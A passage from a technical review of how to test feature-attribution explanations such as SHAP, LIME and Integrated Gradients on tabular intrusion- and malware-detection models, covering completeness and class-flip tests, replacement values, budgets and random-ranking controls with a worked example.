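The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of the record being explained, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal the local behaviour.

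The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so a typical trained network might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets, training ten small neural networks on each. For 20 test records per network, they raised and lowered one numerical feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to infer whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, then checked both inferences against the model's actual responses. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but also failed in many cases.

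This result limits what a user can learn from the attributions, but it does not make them false. For all three detectors in the table, the attribution correctly predicts the effect of setting the packet rate to the baseline value of 0, but not the effect of small changes around 0.8.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs, as a perturbation test does. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, enough runs on randomly altered inputs will almost certainly detect any sizeable response. The method can need many runs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response of more than 1% to a 5% change with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

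### Coverage completeness

In security, an attacker may look for inputs that an explanation method cannot handle. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls a method complete if it can produce a "non-degenerated" explanation for every possible input. A list of zeros, for example, is degenerate.

In one case, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero when it was used to explain why Drebin+, a neural network that detects Android malware, had classified an app as benign. The detector's yes/no inputs record such things as the permissions an app requests and the network addresses in its code. The gradient method attributed the same classification to a combination of touchscreen support, an entry in the phone's app launcher and permission to use the internet.

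Warnecke and colleagues attribute the zeros to how SHAP and LIME sample the model. They describe both methods as fitting a regression to the model's labels for copies of the record with random features set to 0. If every copy keeps the original label, a constant fits the labels perfectly, so every feature's coefficient is zero.

Benign apps are especially prone to this. Only a few features make an app look malicious, so removing some of them from a malicious app often changes the verdict to benign, while removing features from a benign app rarely changes its verdict.

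To estimate how common the problem is, Warnecke and colleagues measured the share of each record's altered copies that the model assigned to the other class. Half would be ideal, but they found that 5% can be enough in some cases. Only 31% of the benign samples in Drebin+ reached 5%. Their appendix repeats the calculation for four security systems.

| System | What it examines | Benign samples reaching 5% | Malicious or vulnerable samples reaching 5% |
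|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Features of Android apps | 24.2% | 97.1% |
| DAMD | Bytecode of Android apps | 5.9% | 94.8% |
| Mimicus+ | PDF documents | 73.5% | 98.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Source code | 90.5% | 99.8% |

The appendix gives inconsistent figures for Drebin+, 24.2% in its table and 32.6% in its text. By any of the reported figures, at least two thirds of the benign apps fall short. This matters to an analyst because malware that the detector misses also gets a benign verdict.

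These percentages measure the risk of an empty explanation, not the number of empty explanations. The risk also depends on whether the regression uses labels or scores. In the running example, a benign flow with a packet rate of 0.2, a SYN-flag ratio of 0.1 and a duration of 0.5 has an attack score of 0.23. Setting any combination of its features to 0 gives a score between 0.10 and 0.33, so every copy is still labelled benign and a regression on the labels returns zeros. A regression on the scores would still have differences to fit. Using scores helps less when a model is so confident that they hardly change.

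Gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid the sampling problem. LRP starts from the network's output and passes "relevance" backwards through the layers, keeping the total the same in each layer. All three are white-box methods, which use the network's internal weights, whereas black-box methods such as SHAP and LIME need only inputs and outputs. Warnecke and colleagues describe several white-box methods as complete by definition because they use these weights.

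That description is slightly too favorable, because plain gradients are all zero wherever the model's output is flat, and Integrated Gradients assigns zero to every feature of a record identical to the baseline.

High coverage is also weak evidence of fidelity. A program that returned the same ranking for every flow would have perfect coverage, because it would never produce an empty explanation.

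### The class-flip test

Arreche, Guntur and colleagues included completeness among six measures in E-XAI, a 2024 framework for evaluating SHAP and LIME on three intrusion datasets and seven types of model. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied the same six measures to white-box methods. They describe completeness as the ability to explain every possible traffic sample correctly, which is close to coverage completeness, but their test measures something else. For each class of traffic, the tester takes a batch of records, with features scaled to 0–1, and follows these steps:

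1. Explain the model's prediction for a record and rank the features.
2. Sweep the top feature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, leaving the others alone, and run the model at each step.
3. If the predicted class changes, count the explanation as valid and go on to the next record.
4. If the class never changes, fix the feature at |original value − 1| and sweep the next feature in the ranking. A feature that was originally 0.8, for example, stays at 0.2.
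5. Stop when the allowed number of features runs out.

The completeness score is the percentage of records whose class changed.

Arreche and Abdallah tested Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLift. DeepLift also works backwards through the network, and its attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the record and for a reference input. The tests used 100 records per class and changed only the top two features. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed.

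| Dataset | Class | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | Normal | 0% | 90% | 96% |
| | Denial of service | 24% | 84% | 99% |
| | Port scan | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| CICIDS-2017 | Normal | 87% | 40% | 81% |
| | Denial of service | 43% | 83% | 97% |
| | Port scan | 98% | 31% | 0% |
| | Botnet | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| | Brute force | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| | Infiltration | 98% | 3% | 0% |
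| | Web attack | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| NSL-KDD | Normal | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| | Denial of service | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| | Probe | 12% | 16% | 24% |
| | User to root | 13% | 46% | 20% |
| | Remote to local | 30% | 34% | 33% |

"Remote to local" attacks gain access to a machine from outside, and "user to root" attacks turn ordinary access into full control.

No method is consistently best. For port scans, LRP passes every time on RoEduNet and never on CICIDS-2017, while DeepLift's pass rate rises from 0% on RoEduNet to 98% on CICIDS-2017. Averaged over the classes, DeepLift scores about 8% on RoEduNet and 86% on CICIDS-2017, while Integrated Gradients scores about 90% and 27%. On NSL-KDD, no method reaches 50% for any class.

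Within one class, a large gap between methods indicates that they chose different features and that perturbing one method's features changed the predicted class more easily. However, the software for Integrated Gradients and LRP could not handle the network's final softmax layer, which converts the outputs into probabilities. Arreche and Abdallah think that leaving this layer out may have affected the completeness scores.

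The test covered only two features because Integrated Gradients and LRP used so much memory that the program often crashed. The procedure for a single record requires a new prediction and a new explanation after every change, but the completeness score uses only the predictions. Two sweeps of 11 values need 22 model runs per record, so a tester who skipped the repeated explanations could probably test more features.

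### Are white-box methods complete by definition?

Despite the low scores, Arreche and Abdallah maintain that white-box methods are "complete by default". They cite Warnecke and colleagues and argue that a method with access to the model's weights has a valid explanation for every sample.

This confuses coverage, which Warnecke and colleagues were referring to, with whether the two highest-ranked features can change the class. Access to the weights lets a method calculate an attribution without depending on favorable random samples, but it does not ensure the second property. DeepLift had full access to the network and still scored 0% on two of the three RoEduNet classes.

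Arreche and Abdallah attribute the failures mainly to the limit of two features. They may well be right, but a poor explanation could also pass with a higher limit, because changing enough features eventually flips the prediction for most records, whatever the ranking. They also suggest that an invalid explanation from a white-box method probably points to a problem with the model. If a pass confirms that the method is complete and a failure is attributed to the feature limit or the model, no result can count against the method.

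The later study also compares its white-box scores, which allowed changes to the top two features, with the earlier study's scores for SHAP and LIME, which allowed changes to the top five. It treats the smaller budget as a handicap for the white-box methods. This is right in one respect, because for a given ranking and model, every record that flips within two features also flips within five, so a larger budget cannot lower the score. A higher white-box score would therefore be informative if the models were comparable, but the earlier study covered seven types of model and the later one only neural networks.

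The results are mixed. On RoEduNet, Integrated Gradients and LRP did much better than SHAP and LIME on normal traffic and slightly worse on the two attacks. On CICIDS-2017, the best method varied by class. SHAP was best or joint best for every class of NSL-KDD, but its three additional features could explain that. In their summary table, Arreche and Abdallah give both the white-box and black-box methods a tick for completeness overall, although they conclude in their discussion that the white-box methods are superior.

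### Working through the class-flip test by hand

The record in the running example has p = 0.8, y = 0.9 and d = 0.1. Its score is 0.85, and the threshold for an "attack" is 0.5.

If the tester may change only one feature, an explanation passes only if it ranks the packet rate first. Setting p to 0 lowers the score to 0.45, which flips the class. Sweeping y never takes the score below 0.58, and sweeping d never takes it below 0.67. The Integrated Gradients explanation passes because it ranks the packet rate first. The SHAP explanation fails because it ranks the SYN-flag ratio first, although its attribution is also correct.

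With two features allowed, every possible ranking passes.

| Top two features | First feature, if its sweep fails | Where the class flips | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, then y or d | (no second sweep needed) | p = 0 | 0.45 |
| y, then p | y fixed at 0.1 | p = 0 | 0.21 |
| y, then d | y fixed at 0.1 | d = 0.7 | 0.49 |
| d, then p | d fixed at 0.9 | p = 0 | 0.29 |
| d, then y | d fixed at 0.9 | y = 0 | 0.42 |

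The correct order, by the size of the Integrated Gradients values, is p, y, d. The reverse order, d, y, p, passes even though the tester never changes the packet rate, which contributed most to the score. A random ranking passes 33% of the time when the tester can change one feature and 100% of the time with two. A completeness score of 100% on this record would therefore be encouraging with one feature but uninformative with two, since any ranking would pass. Arreche and Abdallah report no such control, so their high percentages may partly reflect classes that are easy to flip.

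The test has the opposite problem with a more extreme attack. The record (1, 1, 0) scores 1.00. Setting the packet rate p to 0 lowers the score to 0.50, which still counts as an attack, and the other two features have less effect. No single feature can flip the class, so with a budget of one feature, every explanation fails, including the correct one. With a budget of two, four of the six rankings pass, and the two that fail put the packet rate last. The useful budget therefore varies between records, even for the same model.

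A correct explanation can also fail when another one passes. A normal flow with p = 0, y = 0.5 and d = 0.2 scores 0.31. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.15 to the SYN-flag ratio, −0.04 to the duration and 0 to the packet rate, so it ranks the SYN-flag ratio first. Raising that ratio to 1 brings the score only to 0.46, so this explanation fails. An explanation that ranks the packet rate first passes, because raising p to 0.4 gives 0.51. The packet rate contributed nothing to the original score relative to the baseline, but changing it can move the score the most. The sweep tests how much changing a feature can move the score, whereas the attribution describes how the record's actual values produced it.

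A further problem is that, after an unsuccessful sweep, the test fixes a feature with value x at |x − 1|. This leaves a value of 0.5 unchanged, so the next sweep starts from the same record. With other values, it can move the score in the wrong direction. If an attack has a SYN-flag ratio of 0.1, the rule fixes it at 0.9, which adds 0.24 to the attack score and makes it harder for the next feature to flip the class. Sweeping each feature from 0 to 1 regardless of the others can also produce impossible flows.

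A flip shows that changing certain features can change the predicted class while the other features keep their values, which is useful to an analyst who wants to know whether a prediction was sensitive to those features. It does not show that they mattered most in the original record, that their attributions are the right size, or that the explanation included everything important. A feature can also matter without causing a flip. In the record (1, 1, 0), the packet rate accounts for half of the score, but removing it does not change the class.

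### Other tests under the same name

*Explainability-based Metrics to Help Cyber Operators Find and Correct Misclassified Cyberattacks* (2023) pairs *completeness* with *correctness*. Completeness is whether an explanation includes all the important causes of the detector's decision, and correctness is whether the features it lists really are causes. Short explanations are preferable because operators have little time, but on some public datasets, explanations included all the important causes only when they listed many features. A two-feature explanation could therefore be correct but incomplete.

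Correctness correlated strongly with whether the detector's prediction was right. The study proposes using both measures to direct operators to traffic that the detector may have missed or misclassified. That could be useful in practice, but the correlation makes correctness harder to interpret as a measure of fidelity, which should not depend on whether the prediction is right. A low score might mean that the explanation is poor, or that the detector's decision is unusual in a way that makes any explanation score badly.

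*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to a record that alters the predicted class. In the class-flip test, the explanation determines which features the tester changes. Here, DeepFool determines the changes, and the tester checks whether they include any of the explanation's top k features. If δ is the full set of changes that DeepFool finds, the tester applies a fraction α of it and calculates

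completeness(α) = share of records in which at least one top-k feature has changed in x + αδ

A feature counts as changed if it moves by more than a small tolerance. The fraction α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

On 100 records from each of three traffic datasets from internet-connected devices, SHAP's top features overlapped more often than LIME's with the features DeepFool changed. The April 2026 preprint presented this as evidence that SHAP was better at finding causally relevant features. The published version withdraws the causal interpretation, calls the score a measure of alignment, and acknowledges that counting a single shared feature as success is coarse.

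The shape of the curve is less informative than it appears. Multiplying δ by a fraction α changes the same features by smaller amounts, so as α rises, the score can increase only because more of the changes exceed the tolerance.

Counting one shared feature as success also makes the test very easy to pass when DeepFool changes many features slightly. In the running example, the smallest change that brings the score down to 0.5 lowers the packet rate by 0.46 and the SYN-flag ratio by 0.28, and raises the duration by 0.18. Because all three features change, every ranking gets a perfect score, even if the tester checks only the top-ranked feature.

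## Which replacement values and how large a budget should a test use?

A table row cannot hold a blank, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another number. The result of a perturbation test therefore depends on the replacement value as well as the explanation. Testers usually choose zero, the column's mean or median, a value drawn at random from the column, the original value plus some noise, or a sweep through a fixed list of values.

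### What a replacement means in each kind of column

The meaning of each choice depends on how the tester prepared the column. Besides min-max scaling, testers often use standardisation, which subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

| Replacement | Min-max scaled number | Standardised number | One-hot category | Raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Smallest training value | Column mean | No category, if only the active column changes | Nothing counted, often a real observation |
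| Mean | Column mean | Column mean (0) | Fractions of several categories | Often a fraction, pulled up by a few huge flows |
| Median | Middle value | Middle value, usually not 0 | 0 for any category with less than half the records | A typical count |
| Draw from the column | A value from another record | A value from another record | Valid if all the category's columns come from the same record | A real count |
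| Added noise | A shift by some share of the range | A shift by some share of a standard deviation | No valid category | Possibly a fraction or a negative count |
| Sweep from 0 to 1 | The whole training range | From the mean to one standard deviation above it | Valid only at the ends | Only 0 and 1 are possible counts |

Code that fills removed features with zeros therefore runs a different test on min-max scaled data than on standardised data, and its output does not show which test it ran.

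Zero is a poor replacement value when it carries information. Suppose a detector recognises port scans by a 0 in the reply-bytes column, which means no reply came. Replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing, so the test measures no effect for the feature that triggered the alert. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) describe a related problem in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. If a categorical feature is stored as 0, 1, 2 or 3, then zero is itself one of the categories, and they consider attributions measured from it meaningless.

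The mean can be just as unrepresentative. If nine flows have 10 packets each and one has 9,910, the median is 10 packets but the mean is 1,000, which is unlike any of the ten flows.

Categorical features need separate treatment. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) adds up the attributions of a categorical feature's one-hot columns, so that a feature such as protocol has a single place in the ranking. It then replaces the feature's value with a valid category, using the most common one instead of a median. The deletion curves were noisier when the columns were left separate. A valid category can still contradict the rest of the record, as when a flow changes from TCP to UDP but keeps its TCP flags.

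Software written for images can also supply unsuitable replacement values. Quantus, a widely used library of explanation metrics, offers options called "mean", "black" and "white", which its documentation describes as values calculated from an image array. An image's average brightness is a sensible replacement for its pixels, but in the running example the same option would average the packet rate, the SYN-flag ratio and the duration, giving (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.6. Filling each feature with 0.6 lowers the score by 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10, a near tie with no useful interpretation. Pereira and colleagues used Quantus in their tabular benchmark and had to reshape each record into an image-like array to calculate selectivity. Testers can avoid these replacement values by passing Quantus their own array of column means or medians.

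### One record, several answers

The table shows how the running example's attack score of 0.85 changes when the tester alters one feature at a time. The noise row uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and gives the average size of the change in score, in either direction. The sweep row gives the largest drop in score at any feature value from 0 to 1.

| Replacement | Packet rate, p | SYN-flag ratio, y | Duration, d |
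|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Column mean | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Draw from the column, on average | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Added noise | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Sweep, largest drop | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The packet rate is the most important feature when the test replaces values with zeros, but the SYN-flag ratio is the most important when it replaces them with column means. This is because the SYN-flag ratio of 0.9 is far above its mean of 0.2, while the packet rate of 0.8 is only moderately above its mean of 0.5.

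The duration's contribution even changes sign with the replacement value. The flow's duration of 0.1 is longer than the minimum, which slightly lowers the attack score, but much shorter than the average, which raises it. An analyst could correctly report that the duration counted against an alert or in favour of one, depending on which of these values was used.

Each set of drops also adds up to the correct total, 0.65 with zeros and 0.46 with means, so checking additive completeness cannot show which replacement is better.

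Replacing a feature with random draws gives the same score as replacing it with the mean only on average, and only because this model is linear. A drawn packet rate of 0.9 would raise the score by 0.05 instead of lowering it. In a model with thresholds or interactions, the average output over many draws can differ a lot from the output at the average value.

The right replacement values depend on what the analyst wants to compare the flow with. An analyst asking why a flow looked more suspicious than ordinary traffic needs values from ordinary traffic, such as the medians of benign flows. Zeros suit a comparison with a nearly inactive connection, but only if zero means inactivity in every column.

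### When the explainer and the test share a replacement value

Integrated Gradients takes its replacement values from a baseline record, and SHAP takes them from background data. If the test uses the same values, it partly checks the method against its own definition.

The faithfulness estimates for the running example show how much this can matter.

| Attribution | Test with zeros | Test with means |
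|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from zeros | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| SHAP from the column means | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Testing only with zeros would suggest that Integrated Gradients is more faithful, and testing only with means would suggest the opposite. Both attributions are exact, but each scores lower when the test's replacement values differ from the baseline used to compute it.

Benchmarks with known answers can have the same bias. *XAI-Units* (2025) defines the correct attributions for its test models relative to a baseline, which is zero by default because researchers typically consider it "a neutral choice". A method that uses the mean as its baseline would then deviate from the supposed ground truth even if it calculated its attributions perfectly.

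Using the same value is reasonable when the test checks for calculation errors, since an exact method should get an exact score. To compare methods, the tester needs to give them all the same reference where their software allows it, or report results under several replacements.

### Experiments on tables

Haug and colleagues varied the explainer's baseline and kept the test fixed. They trained shallow neural networks and a support vector machine on five tabular datasets and explained the predictions with Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients. They ran each method with six baselines: a constant, a blurred copy of the record, the record plus Gaussian noise, uniform random values, a sample of training records, and the training record furthest from the one being explained. To test the explanations, they masked the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how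 far the model's F1 score fell.

No baseline was best everywhere. The constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-sample baselines often did well, while the uniform and maximum-distance baselines often did little or no better than a random ranking. Haug and colleagues note that uniform values had been competitive in the earlier image study *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They suggest that uniform draws poorly match the varied columns of a table and so produce reference records unlike the data.

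These results have two weaknesses as evidence about fidelity. The test used only noise as a replacement, which may have favoured baselines that resemble noise. It also measured classification performance, which depends on the correct labels. If a model relies on a misleading feature, removing that feature can improve its F1 score, and an explanation would then score worse for correctly ranking the feature first.

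Hameed and colleagues combined four baselines for the explainer with three replacement values for the test: the median, a value drawn from the column, and a maximum-distance value. They used four public datasets and one synthetic dataset with known coefficients.

The maximum-distance replacement produced the steepest curves. On the synthetic data, performance collapsed after the test had changed about 15% of the features, much faster than the known coefficients implied. Hameed and colleagues compared the curves with the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels. A trained model that performs worse than this floor is probably reacting to strange inputs and not just to lost information. The team measured the area between the floor and the part of each curve below it, while the test was still removing features that ranked above pure noise. For explanations of individual records, this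 area averaged 0.024 with maximum-distance values, 0.007 with medians and 0.008 with draws from the column. A steep fall is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation unless the replacement is also reasonable.

The explainers' baselines were compared by measuring the area between each deletion curve and the curve for a random ranking. A larger area is better.

| Explainer's baseline | Separate ranking for each record | One ranking for the dataset |
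|---|---|---|
| Five nearest training records | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Median | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Sample of training records | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Sample from the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

The baseline matters much more when each record has its own ranking. The median baseline ranked third even though one of the three test replacements was also the median, so any advantage from that match was too small to put it above the sampled baselines. The opposite-class baseline may have had a different advantage. It highlights features that separate the classes, and the test measures how well the model still separates them.

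Intrusion-detection models show similar effects. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, always used column means as the test's replacement values but changed the explainers' own settings. When they replaced the all-zero reference with a training record near the decision threshold, the average correlation on neural networks fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for Integrated Gradients and rose from 0.51 to 0.54 for DeepLift, so DeepLift now scored higher. Changing how LIME generated its altered copies reversed the sign of its correlation in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. That change combined different sampling with a repair step, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

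### What *Back to the Baseline* proved and tested

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show in *Back to the Baseline* that the problem arises even for a linear model. When a deletion test sets features to zero, the score falls fastest if the tester removes them in order of weight × value. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, Gradient × Input and occlusion all produce this order. When the test adds noise to the features instead, the record's values cancel out, so the best order depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best methods are then saliency, which uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the record.

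The second proof by Picard and colleagues has the direction wrong. Their noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so it adds 0.5 on average. In the running example, this raises the attack score by 0.25 for the packet rate and 0.15 for the SYN-flag ratio, and lowers it by 0.10 for the duration. The score therefore falls fastest if the tester starts with the duration, the reverse of the order they call optimal. Their broader point still holds, because replacing values with zeros and adding noise require different orders. If the noise averaged zero, every order would give a linear model the same expected deletion area.

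Their experiments used only images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested explanations of classifications by two networks, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using up to 11 replacements, including zeros, means, noise and shuffled patches. For both networks, changing the replacement substantially changed how the explanation methods ranked on the deletion test.

Insertion rankings were more stable for the ResNet50, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and Picard and colleagues think methods scored well mainly by quickly making the image look normal again. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but this did not make the rankings independent of the replacement values.

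They also found that replacements that removed more information tended to produce stranger images. They measured information removed by the fall in the network's outputs, and strangeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Their own replacement, an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer has almost no activity, improved this trade-off, but each network needs its own image.

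The proof about zeros applies directly to tables, and the running example follows it. The experiments are weaker evidence for tabular data because patches and blurring have no natural equivalent in a flow record. The experiments show that rankings can change a lot, but not how often this happens with tabular models.

### LIME's sampling distribution on network flows

LIME's sampling distribution acts as a replacement rule, because it determines the values in the altered copies. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, compared five distributions (Beta, Gamma, Gaussian, Pareto and Weibull) on CIC-IDS-2018, a large dataset of simulated attacks and normal traffic. They also varied the simple model that LIME fits to the copies, using ridge regression (a linear method), a decision tree or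 a random forest.

They explained predictions from four classifiers, using 5,000 altered copies per explanation and repeating each explanation 30 times. They measured fidelity by the R² of the local fit, and stability by how much the ten highest-ranked features overlapped between repeated runs.

The decision tree reached an R² of about 1.00 with Beta, Gamma and Gaussian sampling for all four classifiers. Ridge regression's R² was as low as 0.047 when it approximated an XGBoost classifier with Gaussian sampling. Beta and Pareto sampling usually gave the most stable explanations. The highest overlap was 0.99, for a decision tree approximating a nearest-neighbour classifier with Pareto sampling. One Gaussian combination had an overlap of only 0.71.

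The low ridge score shows that the usual linear explanation described almost none of the variation among the altered copies. The perfect scores are less informative, because a deep enough decision tree can memorise 5,000 examples and the study does not report a fit on copies the tree had not seen. The R² values also come from different tests, since each distribution produced its own copies. A distribution can score well because it makes the classifier easy to imitate, without making the explanation more accurate for real traffic.

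The study covers one record from each of three classes for every classifier. Repeating an explanation 30 times shows how much it varies for that record, but gives no information about other records.

### How many features should the test change?

A test with too small a budget can miss important features because of saturation, where the model's output is so close to its limit that it hardly moves. Suppose three features each add 2 to the log-odds of an attack, for a total of 6 and a predicted probability of 0.998. Removing the features one by one lowers the probability to 0.982, 0.881 and 0.500, which are drops of about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.38. A test that stops after one feature would find almost no effect on the probability, although each removal lowers the log-odds by 2.

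A budget can also be too large, because all rankings give the same result once the test has removed every feature. The table uses the running example to show the effects of both the replacement values and the budget. It gives the comprehensiveness (the drop in score after removing the top k features) of two rankings and the average over all six possible rankings.

| Features removed | Zeros: p, y, d | Zeros: y, p, d | Zeros: random | Means: p, y, d | Means: y, p, d | Means: random |
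|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.270 | 0.217 | 0.150 | 0.210 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.433 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Average | 0.573 | 0.530 | 0.433 | 0.323 | 0.343 | 0.307 |

The test can distinguish the two explanations only at the first cut-off. After two removals, the same two features are gone under both explanations, and after three, all rankings score the same.

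The useful cut-off is hard to know in advance for a real model, so testers average over several. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) uses cut-offs from 5% to 100% of the columns in large databases. In one of its tasks, testing only the top column would have missed a difference between four explanation methods. All four chose the same top column and had identical fidelity at that cut-off, but one diverged from the others at most larger cut-offs.

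Averaging over cut-offs makes real differences look smaller, because cut-offs near 100% add the same amount to every score. Publishing the whole curve is better, with the cut-offs concentrated around the number of features an analyst would read. Cut-offs of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 features would be reasonable for a 43-column flow table.

### Why a test needs a random-ranking control

With means as replacements, the ranking that puts the packet rate first scores 0.150 at the first cut-off, slightly below the random average of 0.153. With zeros, the same ranking scores 0.400, compared with a random average of 0.217. Neither score can be interpreted without the random average, because that average depends on the replacement, the budget and the model. Every ranking of the running example passed the class-flip test with two features.

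The control has to use the same records, replacements and cut-offs as the explanation, and it should include enough random rankings to show their spread. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared rank correlations with a random level of about 0.00. For models trained on California Housing, a dataset of house prices, SHAP scored between 0.58 and 0.66. On Wine Quality, which has 11 chemical features, the two explainers averaged only 0.29 and 0.31.

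The correlation for a random ranking of n features averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). With 11 features the standard deviation is 0.32, so a correlation of 0.3 on one wine could easily arise by chance, but an average of 0.3 over hundreds of wines would be strong evidence that the explanations contain some information.

Beating the random control is still easy. If the same few columns matter throughout the dataset, a single ranking used for every record would often beat it too. Adding such a fixed ranking as a second control shows whether the explanations capture anything specific to each record.

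### How large should each change be?

Noise that looks small on a scaled column can be large in real units. One Quantus function adds uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02 by default. If flow durations in the training data run from 0 to 120 seconds and are scaled to between 0 and 1, this noise shifts a duration by up to 2.4 seconds. If one outlier extends the range to 12,000 seconds, the shift can reach 240 seconds, and a 12-second flow could end up with a duration of −228 seconds.

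Small noise can also leave a model's output unchanged. Decision trees compare features with thresholds, so their output changes only when a feature crosses one. If the noise is too small for that, the test will score important features as irrelevant. Testing several noise scales shows whether the ranking of the explanation methods depends on the scale.

A fixed sweep has a similar problem with its step size. In the column that extends to 12,000 seconds, a sweep in steps of 0.1 of the range tests 0, 1,200, 2,400 seconds and so on. If the detector reacts to durations between 1 and 60 seconds, the sweep misses that range. Stepping through percentiles of the training data would place most of the tested values where most flows are.

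### How many draws and records?

A test that uses random replacements or random sets of features gives a slightly different result each time. For a correlation r calculated from n independent draws, the usual approximation first converts it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), with both ends converted back to correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.5:

| Draws | 95% interval |
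|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

A test with 20 draws may not distinguish an explanation that is almost unrelated to the model's responses from one that describes them quite well. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces an attribution method related to SHAP, reports using 100 runs with six features each for faithfulness correlation. For a single record, a correlation of 0.5 would then be uncertain by roughly 0.15 in either direction.

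The approximation assumes that the pairs of numbers are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a model's scores cluster near 0 and 1. A bootstrap is safer. It recalculates the score on many random resamples of the results and takes the range of the middle 95% of the recalculated values. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* reports such intervals.

More draws cannot compensate for too few records. Suppose fidelity varies between records with a standard deviation of 0.2, and individual draws add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average is

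√(0.2²/R + 0.3²/(R × D))

where R is the number of records and D the number of draws per record. Three records with 30 draws each give a standard error of 0.12. Ninety records with one draw each need the same number of draws and give 0.04.

The records also have to be different enough to count separately. One flood attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and testing 500 of them adds little information beyond testing a few. Sampling across attacks, days and victims gives a more reliable estimate.

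Computation limits all of these choices, since the number of model runs is roughly records × cut-offs × draws × rankings. With 1,000 records, 10 cut-offs, 20 draws, one explanation and 10 random rankings, the test needs 2.2 million runs. The explainer has a separate budget. Hameed and colleagues found that about 50 background records were enough to reproduce the dataset-wide rankings from the full training set, but they suspected that 50 were too few for Kernel SHAP on a dataset with 561 features. In such a case, a poor score may be due to too few samples rather than a fault in the method.

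### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It is their own proposal, not an agreed standard. The items are:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, including any grouping
3. the baseline or reference data
4. how the method represents a missing feature
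5. the path or sampling strategy
6. the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. the result of a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights
9. at least one measure of fidelity and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply

The checklist mainly describes the explainer, so a fidelity test needs some additional items. In their tabular example, a credit-risk model explained with SHAP, Sarpong and Commey report an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but they give no control. In the running example, an explanation that assigned zero to every feature would have an infidelity of 0.0038 under the same noise, because the score barely changes. A reader cannot tell from 0.012 alone whether the credit explanation is good. Sarpong and Commey also omit the number of records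 tested.

The following entries would let another tester reproduce one result from the running example.

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Attack score from 0 to 1, not log-odds |
| Features | Three min-max scaled numbers, ungrouped |
| Explainer | Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline |
| Ranking | Largest absolute attribution first |
| Replacement in the test | Column means from the training data |
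| Measure and cut-offs | Comprehensiveness after removing one and two features |
| Random draws and seed | None, because the replacement is fixed |
| Records | One, chosen as an illustration |
| Random-ranking control | 0.153 and 0.307, averaged over all six rankings |
| Result | 0.150 and 0.360 |
| Uncertainty across records | Not measurable from one record |

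## What happens when the altered record could not occur?

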